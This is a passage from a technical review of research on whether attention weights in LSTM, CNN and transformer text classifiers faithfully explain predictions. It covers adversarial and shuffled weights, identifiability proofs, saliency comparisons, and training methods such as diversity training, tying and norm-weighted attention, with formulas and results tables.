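If the explanation gives $x^*$ a positive weight, the model's confidence should fall when $x^*$ is removed, so $\Delta C$ should be positive. If confidence rises instead, $x^*$ was evidence against the answer, even though its weight marked it as evidence for the answer. Because removing an item can produce unnatural inputs, the results are averages over three removal methods: deleting the item, masking it, and setting its attention weight to zero.

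Across models that were mostly LSTMs and convolutional networks with an attention layer, raw attention failed this test 31% of the time, meaning that the item with the highest attention weight pushed the model away from its answer. Random scores failed 43% of the time, integrated gradients 10%, and attention multiplied by its gradient 7%. One Yelp review in the paper contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model labelled it negative, and attention could only mark both phrases as important.

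The missing sign is only part of the problem. On Yelp, raw attention failed 31% of the time. Multiplying attention by the sign of the gradient reduced the failure rate to 16%, while multiplying it by the size of the gradient alone reduced the rate to 15%. The size can help only by changing which item comes first, so attention must often have ranked the wrong item first. Using both the size and the sign reduced the failure rate to 2%.

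Lopardo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion mathematically. They derived exact formulas for the gradient and LIME scores of a classifier with a single layer of several attention heads, and compared these scores with the attention weights. The scores depend on the vectors that attention averages and on the final layer, both of which the weights leave out. In one sentiment example, every method gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input showed that it made the review more negative. Both the average and the maximum of the attention weights across heads ranked "popular" first, which none of the other methods did.

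### The case for saliency methods

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova argue that researchers who judge attention by comparing it with gradients might as well use the gradients. They observe that researchers studying attention as explanation usually want to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, and usually have a model developer in mind. A developer needs a faithful explanation more than a plausible one, to find out what the model is doing, including anything it does wrong. Saliency methods, such as gradient methods and leave-one-out, were designed for that purpose. They generally take account of the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle, after an encoder may already have mixed information from different words.

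Convenience is also a weak argument for attention. Attention weights take one forward pass to compute, while a plain gradient takes a forward and a backward pass and about one line of code. Word alignment in translation models is the task that first made heatmaps popular, and Ding and colleagues (2019), cited by Bastings and Filippova, found that saliency methods gave better alignments than attention.

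Bibal and colleagues offer two replies. The first is that a model learns its attention weights anyway, which is a reason to hope that attention explains predictions but not evidence that it does. The second is that the debate has led researchers to develop more faithful forms of attention, which is a reason to keep studying it. Bastings and Filippova also support further study, and they accept that attention may suit other users and purposes. For example, Strout and colleagues (2019) found that people completed a task faster with attention trained on human explanations than with ordinary attention.

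Saliency methods don't always work, which is a more serious difficulty for their argument. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some are unreliable, and that a list of scores for separate words can never fully explain a complicated model. Neely and colleagues found that saliency methods disagreed in DistilBERT, so a developer who switches from attention to saliency still has to choose between methods that give very different answers. Liu and colleagues also ran their test on two transformers that answer questions about pictures, where integrated gradients failed 42% of the time, raw attention 45%, and random scores 47%.

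For the recurrent classifiers at the centre of the 2019 debate, the evidence favours gradients over raw attention. But combining the two often gave the best results, both in Serrano and Smith's removal test and in Liu and colleagues' test of direction. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) also combines them. It states that attention weights alone do not give faithful scores for the input, and multiplies them by their positive gradients before calculating Shapley values. This assumes that most of the information that affects the output passes through attention, which has to be checked for each model.

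## Does it matter if other attention weights give the same prediction?

Jain and Wallace replaced their models' attention weights with very different ones, and the predictions usually stayed almost the same. They argued that a heatmap of attention weights cannot explain a prediction if contradictory weights would have produced the same prediction. This became the most disputed argument in the debate. If such weights exist, a reader cannot conclude from the heatmap alone that the model needed the darkly shaded words, although this does not prove the heatmap wrong.

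### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace first kept the encoder's vectors fixed, randomly shuffled the attention weights among the words, and computed the prediction again. They did this 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small even when the model had put a large weight on one word. For example, the heatmap for one negative film review highlights "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of only 0.006.

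They then searched for adversarial attention, meaning weights that differ as much as possible from the original ones but leave the prediction almost unchanged. To measure the difference between two sets of weights $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \alpha') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \alpha_j \ln\frac{\alpha_j}{m_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \alpha'_j \ln\frac{\alpha'_j}{m_j}, \qquad m_j = \frac{\alpha_j + \alpha'_j}{2}$$

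The distance between the two sets of weights is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 when no word has weight in both. The search adjusted the weights directly to maximize this distance while changing the model's output by no more than 0.01 in text classification or 0.05 in question answering. For many texts, it found weights close to the maximum distance from the originals. In the film review, the new weights highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the probability was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction.

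Such weights were only slightly harder to find when the model had concentrated its attention on one word. Every dataset contained texts where the model had put a high weight on one word and the search still found a very different set of weights.

The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital notes. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only weights similar to the original ones. Jain and Wallace guessed that a few words identify diabetes reliably, so the model's confidence drops when those words lose their weight. Results for notes without diabetes were like those for the other datasets, which makes sense if no particular words rule the disease out.

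### Why there are so many alternatives

A classifier with two labels produces a single number, and many different weighted averages can give the same number. Suppose that the final layer's weights are $w$ and that attention feeds directly into this layer. Leaving out any constant, the score before the model converts it into a probability is

$$s = \sum_j \alpha_j\, a_j, \qquad a_j = w^\top h_j$$

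where $a_j$ is the score that the model would give if all the attention were on word $j$. In "dull slow film", let these values be −2, −2.5 and 0. The original weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give a score of −1.94, or a probability of about 0.13 that the review is positive. Weights of 0.02, 0.76 and 0.22 give exactly the same score. In the second heatmap "slow" is darkest and "dull" is almost white. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two is about 0.28.

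Alternative weights must sum to one and give the same score. With three words, these two conditions leave one direction in which the weights can move. With 179 words, the average length of an IMDB review, they leave 177. The weights must also stay positive, but this only limits how far they can move. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who replied to Jain and Wallace later in 2019, used the same count to argue that the search was bound to succeed.

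The tolerance of 0.01 is also looser when the model is already confident. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −4.6, and any score below about −3.9 keeps the probability within the tolerance. If the probability were 0.5, the score could move by only 0.04. So the search is least constrained on the clearest reviews, where a reader might expect the heatmap to be most reliable.

Other attention weights are less likely to give the same prediction when a task has more possible answers. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that randomly shuffling the weights had much more effect on the CNN questions, where the model chooses among many names. They also noticed that in the question-answering examples Jain and Wallace published, the adversarial weights had moved to another occurrence of the correct word, so the two heatmaps look different but highlight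 the same answer.

Something similar can happen in sentiment classification. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) gives the example of a film review with several favourable passages, any one of which would be enough for a positive label if it received a high weight. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Moving the weight from one passage to another changes the heatmap but not the prediction, and both heatmaps show real evidence.

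### Non-unique weights in transformers

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved a stricter version of the counting argument for transformers in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. An attention head multiplies its weights by value vectors, which have 64 numbers each in BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Keeping the head's output fixed therefore imposes at most 64 conditions on the weights at each position, and requiring the weights to sum to one adds another. If the text has $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the weights can move in at least $n - 65$ directions without changing the output. That is at least 63 directions for a text of 128 tokens and 447 for one of 512. The head's output stays exactly the same, rather than the same within a tolerance, and so does everything that later layers compute from it.

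We learn less from the proof about how different the alternative weights can look. Softmax makes every weight positive, so a small change is always possible, but only until the first weight reaches zero. If nearly all the weight is on one token, the others are already close to zero, and the weights may be able to change very little. So a long text has other valid weights, but they may produce nearly the same heatmap.

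Brunner and colleagues also removed the part of the attention weights that has no effect. This part disappears when the head multiplies the weights by the value vectors, and they called the remainder effective attention. On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, the correlation between raw and effective attention was perfect below 64 tokens and fell as the passages got longer. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention is highest on a marker that separates passages of text, but effective attention lacks this peak, so a heatmap of the raw weights would highlight a token whose weight mostly has no effect. However, some effective attention values can be negative, so a reader can't interpret them as shares of a total.

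Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that the proof treats the weights as if they could be chosen freely, whereas a head computes them by comparing queries with keys. Each query and key also has 64 numbers, which limits the patterns of weights that the head can produce over a whole text. For each IMDB review they tested, all between 66 and 128 tokens long, they constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights that kept the head's output the same. A head of that size could not have produced any of them.

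This makes the weights more nearly unique than the proof suggests, but it doesn't prove they are unique, because the group drew the alternatives at random and a head might still be able to produce some carefully chosen ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also enlarged the value vectors to 512 numbers. In their single-layer classifiers, this kept the weights unique for texts of up to about 380 tokens. With keys of the usual size, the new design was more accurate than the standard one on all ten datasets, though it also had more parameters.

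In a text of fewer than 64 tokens, a head's output normally determines its attention weights completely. But even unique weights don't necessarily show how much each word affected the model's final answer.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests

One of Wiegreffe and Pinter's two objections to the argument from alternatives is that experimenters cannot choose attention weights freely, because the model computes them with a layer trained together with the encoder and the final layer. Jain and Wallace bypassed this attention layer and chose new weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any single model would produce all of them. They had acknowledged that the trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce such weights. Ju and colleagues (2021), quoted by Bibal and colleagues, went further and wrote that a model with manipulated weights cannot count as a trained model.

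The other objection is that attention provides one explanation of a prediction, which may still be true even if another exists.

However, they did not reject the experiment altogether. In a talk on *Attention is not not Explanation*, they proposed that attention can be a faithful explanation only if the model needs it to perform well, the weights are hard to change without changing the predictions, and the weights are also useful outside the model. They designed four tests around these conditions and ran them on LSTMs for Jain and Wallace's classification tasks.

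The first test retrained each model with the same weight on every word. F1 hardly fell on AG News (0.964 to 0.960) or the hockey and baseball posts (0.942 to 0.934). Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept the SST film reviews (0.831 to 0.822) as a borderline case. F1 fell more on IMDB (0.902 to 0.879), type of anaemia (0.938 to 0.899) and diabetes (0.775 to 0.706).

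This is a good reason not to judge attention in general by the news datasets. But it doesn't help someone reading a news classifier's heatmaps, because the shading doesn't show that the model could do without its attention weights. Retraining with equal weights can also make attention seem less necessary than it is, since the rest of the model adapts to them. Vashishth and colleagues' IMDB classifier lost much more accuracy when equal weights replaced its own only at test time.

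Training starts from random numbers determined by a seed. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their seeds, to find out how much attention weights vary when nobody is trying to change them. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied widely for notes on patients without diabetes. That variation makes it less impressive that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights for the same notes.

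**A trained alternative.** The most direct answer to their own first objection was to train a whole new LSTM that copies the original model's predictions while computing different attention weights. For each text, training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the original model and $a$ the alternative. TVD measures the change in the answer probabilities, as in Jain and Wallace's leave-one-out test. KL is another measure of the distance between two sets of weights, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes them further apart. The table shows the most accurate alternatives whose weights were on average at least 0.4 from the original by Jensen-Shannon divergence.

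| Dataset | F1, original model | F1, alternative model | Mean change in prediction | Mean distance between weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

These distances are larger than the 0.28 between the two heatmaps of "dull slow film", and the models classify about as well as before. So Jain and Wallace's result holds at least partly for weights that a trained model would compute.

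How far the weights can move without hurting performance depends on the task. On IMDB, a larger $\lambda$ raised the distance to 0.615, and F1 was still 0.905. On SST, the weights could move almost arbitrarily far without hurting performance, even though they had hardly varied between seeds, so weights can be stable without being necessary. On diabetes, F1 fell to 0.690 at a distance of 0.646, which is worse than with equal weights. The predictions changed fastest for the notes that indicate diabetes, as in Jain and Wallace's search.

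Training a single model for all texts also gave less extreme heatmaps than searching text by text. In an IMDB review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's method put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained alternative still gave several words more than 0.1 each. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the weights are considerably harder to manipulate than the original search had suggested. When $\lambda$ was zero, so that nothing pushed the weights apart, the new models' weights were within 0.1 of the original weights on average, which suggests that ordinary training favours certain weights even if others would give the same prediction.

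In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights help a simpler model that processes each word separately, without context. They imposed fixed weights on this model during both training and testing. The figures are F1 scores, and the alternative LSTM uses $\lambda = 0.001$.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
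| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Alternative LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights worked better than those the simple model learned itself, so they are not arbitrary. On three of the four datasets, the alternative LSTM's weights were much worse, and on SST and IMDB they were worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about how words relate to the label, which an adversary can't easily imitate.

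The exception was anaemia, where the alternative weights were as good a guide as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed this to the dataset having many positive examples, each containing a few telling words that any useful set of weights has to include. The alternative weights for anaemia were also closer to the original ones, at a distance of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 elsewhere. That is a small difference to account for such a different result, and they did not test the explanation.

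There are two reasons for caution about the other three datasets. First, the LSTM reads the whole text before it computes its weights, so the weights can reflect its classification. If it classifies a mixed review as negative and puts its weight on the negative words, the simple model only has to recognize those words as negative, and part of its good score is due to the LSTM. Second, the alternative LSTM reached an F1 of 0.905 on IMDB, although the simple model scored only 0.700 with its weights (last row). An LSTM can therefore classify reviews well while its heatmap is a poor guide to the words that matter for the task. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such weights, but accuracy alone would not reveal it if it did.

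Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that Jain and Wallace's correlation results were convincing, and they confirmed that alternative weights exist for LSTMs on some tasks. They wrote that anyone who wants attention to provide the one true explanation of a prediction should therefore be cautious. In their 2020 AIhub summary of the work, *explaining machine learning models for natural language*, they added that they could not say with certainty what attention weights show about models in general.

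Naim and Asher later removed the part of the weights that has no effect on the average, much as Brunner and colleagues had done for transformers. They applied this to original and adversarial weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, and report that what remained was nearly the same in both, except on the hockey and baseball posts, where the adversarial model's predictions had also changed. This would mean that the heatmaps differed mostly in ways that didn't affect the model. But the method can't explain all alternative weights, because it only reconciles those that produce the same average vector, and a classifier with two labels can reach the same prediction from quite different averages.

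### Must an explanation be the only one?

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, the two sides rely on different assumptions. Jain and Wallace assume that a model's reasoning is similar whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, so an explanation that can change while the decision stays the same must be unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained alternative depends more on the assumption that two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.

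Neither assumption is true in general. One film classifier might count the positive and negative words in the whole review, while another might rely on the last sentence. The two would give the same prediction for most reviews, but faithful heatmaps of them would look different. For the same reason, the alternative LSTM's heatmap may accurately describe that LSTM without showing that the original model's heatmap is wrong.

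Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, use an account of causal explanation from the philosophy of science. On this account, showing that one thing causes another requires a "surgical" intervention, which changes the supposed cause and holds every other relevant factor fixed. They argue that nobody can do this with attention, because the weights depend on everything the earlier layers have computed, so attention weights alone can never causally explain what a model does. They leave room for other kinds of explanation, such as mathematical ones. They also argue that an alternative heatmap is not wrong just because it highlights an unexpected word, since the word may have a real connection with the label that people have overlooked.

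Grimsley and colleagues' general conclusion goes too far. Jain and Wallace set the attention weights by hand and kept all the encoder's vectors the same, which is easy to do in a computer program. This is a clean test of whether the prediction depends on how the model weights those vectors. But Grimsley and colleagues are right that neither this test nor Serrano and Smith's removal test shows how much each word matters.

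Jain and Wallace's experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the title of their paper. If a prediction stays the same under most other weights, the weights the model computed do not explain why it gave that answer rather than another. This holds even if, as Wiegreffe and Pinter argue, the model would never have computed the other weights. But the experiment doesn't show that "waste" was unimportant in the film review. The vector for "was" may have carried information about "waste", or the review may have contained enough other evidence for a negative label.

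It also matters how often the weights can change without changing the prediction. Because faithfulness comes in degrees, Jacovi and Goldberg suggest measuring it separately for particular tasks and kinds of input. For notes that indicate diabetes, for example, neither the search nor the trained alternative could move the weights far without changing the predictions, so a heatmap is more trustworthy there than for a film review.

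Whether an explanation has to be unique depends on what the reader wants to know. Jain and Wallace thought a model should highlight every good reason for a prediction, but accepted that others might be satisfied with one sufficient reason. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", a heatmap that marks only "awful" may be enough for someone checking that the negative label is reasonable. But a heatmap that leaves out some of the words a model used can't show that the model ignored a particular word, such as a pronoun that reveals a job applicant's gender. Bibal and colleagues report that researchers have trained models whose heatmaps hid words the models relied on, and that these heatmaps misled readers.

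## Why do attention weights and importance differ, and can training align them?

An attention weight can misrepresent a word's importance because the vector it multiplies also contains information about other words, because the weight doesn't measure what that vector contributes to the answer, or because the pattern of weights itself encodes the answer. Researchers have tried to fix all three problems. Training can make predictions depend much more on the attention weights, usually with little loss of accuracy, but the best importance scores still combine the weights with other information from the model.

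### Vectors that describe several words

When a recurrent encoder reads "dull slow film", the vector at "film" also carries information about "dull" and "slow". This context mixing lets a model put a high weight on "film" while getting most of its evidence from "dull". If every vector summarises the whole review, moving the weight from one to another hardly changes the prediction.

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how alike an LSTM's hidden states are. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of them all:

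$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \cos(h_j, \bar{h})$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across the datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions. A weighted average of vectors that point roughly the same way also points that way, so the final layer receives similar input whatever the weights are. This would explain why Jain and Wallace could often shuffle a model's weights and hardly change its predictions.

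Conicity can't be the whole explanation. It is high when all the vectors share a large constant part, but the final layer can cancel that part and respond to the small differences that remain. The hidden states had higher conicity for diabetes (0.61) than for Yelp reviews (0.53), yet diabetes was the task where Jain and Wallace, using similar LSTMs, found that positive predictions depended heavily on the attention weights.

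The group tried two ways of making hidden states less alike. An "orthogonal" LSTM subtracts from each new hidden state the part that points in the average direction of the earlier ones. Diversity training leaves the LSTM unchanged and adds conicity to the training loss. The table compares ordinary and diversity-trained LSTMs. Its correlations are between attention weights and gradients. They use the sizes of the scores instead of their ranks, so the order of unimportant words matters less than it does for Kendall's tau.

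| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, diverse | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 81.8 | 80.0 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Yelp | 95.6 | 95.4 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes | 92.3 | 92.0 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Quora (same question or not) | 78.7 | 78.4 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| SNLI (inference) | 78.2 | 77.0 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 40.1 | 40.2 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
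| CNN (questions on news) | 63.1 | 58.2 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Diversity training raised the correlation on every task here except SNLI, and it reduced accuracy only slightly except on the CNN questions. It also moved attention away from punctuation. On Yelp, punctuation makes up 11% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the ordinary model's attention, and diversity training reduced this to 3.1%. Annotators who compared heatmaps preferred the diverse model's for 72.3% of the Yelp reviews and 99.0% of the simplest bAbI questions, which is evidence that the new weights are more plausible.

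Mohankumar and colleagues also report that, in the diverse LSTM, shuffling the weights changed the output much more and removing highly weighted hidden states flipped decisions sooner. Both results follow almost directly from making the hidden states different from one another, and neither shows that each hidden state represents its own word. The hidden states must still carry context, because the diverse LSTM answered every one-fact bAbI question correctly, while a model that processed each word separately answered only 42%.

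In a more informative test, the group trained a separate network to pick out a small set of words from which each classifier could still predict well. On the eight text classification datasets, the diverse LSTM gave its set about 54% more attention than the ordinary LSTM gave its own.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, trace the problem to the training objective. A classifier has to get the label right, and nothing rewards its encoder for keeping information about each word. They tried "tying", which penalises the distance between a hidden state $h_t$ and the vector $e_t$ of the word at that position:

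$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They also tried hiding 15% of the words and training the encoder to predict them while it learned to classify. The table gives F1 in percent for models with additive attention, and the points lost after shuffling the trained weights.

| Dataset | F1, ordinary | F1, tied | Loss, ordinary | Loss, tied | Loss, hidden words |
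|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 83.5 | 5.0 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 95.0 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| Hockey or baseball | 90.9 | 91.4 | 14.1 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 87.1 | 13.4 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
| Type of anaemia | 92.4 | 91.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 37.7 |

Tying made every model more dependent on its attention weights and lowered F1 by about one point at most. Attaching the word vector to the hidden state made little difference on four of the five datasets, presumably because the final layer could ignore the attached part.

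The pair also found a more direct reason why changing the attention weights had little effect on the ordinary models' predictions. If $a_j$ is the score the model would give with all its attention on word $j$, the actual score is $\sum_j \alpha_j a_j$. In a film review they plotted, nearly every word, including those with no sentiment, gave about the same probability on its own as the whole review did. When all the $a_j$ are equal, the weights cannot affect the score, because they sum to one. Tying kept the scores of neutral words close to the boundary between the two labels, so only a few words could produce a confident prediction.

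This convincingly explains why shuffled weights gave the same predictions, but it doesn't establish that the new weights are faithful. Tutek and Šnajder did not delete words from the text and rerun the model. They also describe a faithful heatmap as one that highlights the words a human reader would find relevant, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausible. They say their methods are "by no means" foolproof.

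Their preliminary results for deeper encoders are less encouraging. In an ordinary LSTM with three layers, shuffling the weights lowered performance by only 0.7 points on SST and 0.1 on AG News, so extra layers seem to make the weights matter even less. Tying still helped, but on IMDB the drop from shuffling shrank from 43.3 points with one layer to 21.3 with three.

### What the weight multiplies

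Even if every vector described only its own word, an attention weight would not show how much that word contributes to the model's score. Suppose a text has two words, A and B, with attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The model would give a score of 0.1 if all its attention were on A, and 3 if it were all on B. A therefore contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and B contributes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, for a total score of 0.68. B contributes 7.5 times as much as A, even though a heatmap of the weights would show A as four times as dark.

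Removing each word in turn can give different answers about which one matters more, depending on whether the remaining attention weight is rescaled to one.

| Word removed | Score without rescaling | Change | Score with rescaling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.08 | 3.00 | +2.32 |
| B | 0.08 | −0.60 | 0.10 | −0.58 |

Without rescaling, B has the larger effect. With rescaling, A does, and removing it raises the score, so A now looks like strong evidence against the answer. If $s$ is the original score, the rescaled removal of word $j$ lowers it by

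$$\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(a_j - s)$$

A word whose own score equals $s$ has no effect in this test, however high its weight. Removal without rescaling measures a word's contribution to the total, while removal with rescaling shows what the model would have output if it had spread its attention over the other words. Serrano and Smith's removal test uses rescaling. Neither version is the same as deleting the word from the text.

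The example also helps explain why multiplying attention by its gradient did well in the tests by Serrano and Smith and by Liu and colleagues. The gradient of the score with respect to the weight $\alpha_j$ is $a_j$, so the product is $\alpha_j a_j$, which is 0.08 for A and 0.6 for B. The product is negative for any word that counts against the answer.

The formulas of Lopardo and colleagues show how gradients and LIME treat the same quantities. For a single attention head, the gradient with respect to the input vector $x_t$ of word $t$ is

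$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t} = \alpha_t \left[\, W_v^\top w + \frac{a_t - s}{\sqrt{m}}\, W_k^\top q \,\right]$$

where $w$ holds the final layer's weights, $q$ is the query, $m$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that turn $x_t$ into a value and a key. The first term in the brackets covers the word's effect through its value and is the same for every word. The other covers its effect on the attention weights, and it contains the same difference $a_t - s$ as removal with rescaling. Multiplying the gradient by the input vector turns the first part into the contribution $\alpha_t a_t$.

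To produce its nearby inputs, LIME replaces random words with an "unknown word" token. For a long text in which every word is different, its score for word $t$ is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t a_t - \alpha_t^{\circ} a_t^{\circ}\right)$$

where $\alpha_t^{\circ}$ and $a_t^{\circ}$ are the weight and score at that position when unknown-word tokens fill the whole text. LIME therefore compares the word's contribution with that of its replacement. If the final layer ignores the word's value, $a_t$ is zero and the attention weight drops out, even if it is 0.8. Lopardo and colleagues count this as an advantage. But the formula also shows that LIME's scores depend on the replacement token, since a word that contributes as much as the token would get a score near zero.

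In a test on a 99-token review, this approximation closely matched LIME's scores. The formulas apply to a single layer without the other nonlinear steps of a full transformer, and the approximation errors could accumulate in deeper models.

### Measuring or changing the missing factor

In a full transformer there is no simple equivalent of $a_j$, because many later layers process what an attention head produces. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of each vector that a head adds to its output:

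$$\lVert \alpha_j f(x_j) \rVert$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the value vector for token $j$ after multiplication by the head's output matrix. The method, called norm-weighted attention, needs no extra training. Researchers applied it to BERT using 992 Wikipedia passages.

BERT puts a lot of attention on punctuation and on the separator between two passages. These tokens contribute little, because their vectors have small norms. For the separator, attention weight and vector norm had a rank correlation of −0.69, so high weights tended to go with small norms. Clark and colleagues (2019) had suggested that a head puts its weight on the separator when it has nothing useful to collect, and the small norms support that idea.

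For tokens other than markers, commas and full stops, the rank correlation was only −0.06. Vector lengths within a head typically varied by about 22% around the average, so the correction is usually modest for these tokens. But it reduces the contribution of very common words, whose vectors tended to be shorter even though their attention weights were not consistently lower.

Translation gives a clearer measure of the benefit. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer and compared its attention with human word alignments, using the alignment error rate, where 0 is a perfect match. They tried linking the weights to the word the model was about to produce and to the word it had just produced. These are the results for the best layer in each case.

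| Output word | Attention weights | Norm-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|
| About to be produced | 0.477 | 0.414 |
| Just produced | 0.298 | 0.250 |

Norms reduced the error in both rows, and the lowest error was below the 0.284 of the automatic aligner fast-align, although GIZA++ scored 0.210. But choosing the right output word helped more than using norms. This result also makes a one-word shift a more likely cause of Koehn and Knowles's strange German-to-English alignments. Averaged over all layers, the error for the word just produced was still 0.604 with norms, so a layer picked at random would usually give a poor alignment.

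A vector's norm measures its length, not its importance. Later layers may not use a long vector, and two long vectors pointing in opposite directions can cancel out. Norms also have no sign, so they can't separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, changed the model itself. They multiply each vector by a second number $g_j$, which depends only on the word and not on its context:

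$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j\, g_j\, h_j$$

They hoped that a less contextual average would reduce context mixing. In the simplest version, called linear task-scaling, the model learns one number for each word in the vocabulary, multiplies the word's input vector by it, and adds up the entries to get $g_j$. The models classified texts about as well as before.

They tested the explanations by deleting words and rerunning the whole model, which is closer to what a reader means by importance than setting weights to zero. The table shows the average share of tokens they had to delete before the decision flipped, so lower is better. The last encoder processes each word separately.

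| Encoder | Weights, ordinary | Weights, scaled model | Weights × gradient, ordinary | Weights × gradient, scaled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| GRU | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Convolutional | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| No context | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Most of the improvement is in the measures that use the gradient. The plain weights improved only somewhat for BERT and the recurrent models, and got slightly worse for the other two. They also got worse at finding the single most important word. With additive attention, deleting the word with the highest weight flipped 8.4% of decisions in the ordinary models and 7.3% in the scaled ones. When words were ranked by weight multiplied by gradient instead, deleting the top word flipped 11.7% and 14.0%, respectively.

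The formula suggests that this happens because some of a word's importance has moved from $\alpha_j$ into $g_j$, which a heatmap of the weights doesn't show. The gradient with respect to $\alpha_j$ includes $g_j$, so multiplying $\alpha_j$ by this gradient recovers the missing factor. The method gives researchers a better importance score, but it doesn't make an ordinary heatmap much more trustworthy.

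Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that their combined score needed fewer deletions to flip a decision than integrated gradients and two other standard methods in 40 of 50 comparisons. However, they applied their score to the scaled models and the standard methods to the ordinary ones. A scaled model may rely on fewer words, which would make its decisions easier to flip under any good ranking. Scaling also reduced deletions for the standard methods in most cases, which is consistent with this explanation. A model that relies on fewer words is still useful, because an accurate explanation of it can be shorter. On hospital notes, the average number of deletions fell from 220 tokens to 44.

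### When the pattern of weights gives away the answer

The layer that computes attention weights often has access to the whole text, so it can infer the label and encode it in the choice of which words to weight. For example, a classifier could put its weight on the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The final layer would then need only the position of the weight to predict the label. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, call such patterns combinatorial shortcuts.

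They demonstrated the effect by adding the letters A, B, C and D to every IMDB review and allowing attention only on these letters and the first five words. The letters carry no information about the film, but the attention query came from the whole review. The figures show how the attention weight was distributed, in percent, when the model simply added up the weighted vectors.

| Reviews | A | B | C | D | First five words |
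|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 31.7 |
| Negative | 0.1 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 18.5 | 6.5 |

The model had turned the letters into a code for the label. The team guesses that these letters were chosen because the pretrained vector for "A" happened to be slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the other three were closer to "bad". With a more complex network after the attention layer, the letters received 85.2% of the weight for negative reviews but only 17.0% for positive ones.

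A removal test could mislead here, because "A" only signals the verdict. The evidence for that verdict is in the parts of the review that the attention layer used to choose "A". Setting the weight on "A" to zero might well change the prediction, which would wrongly suggest that the heatmap shows the reason for the prediction.

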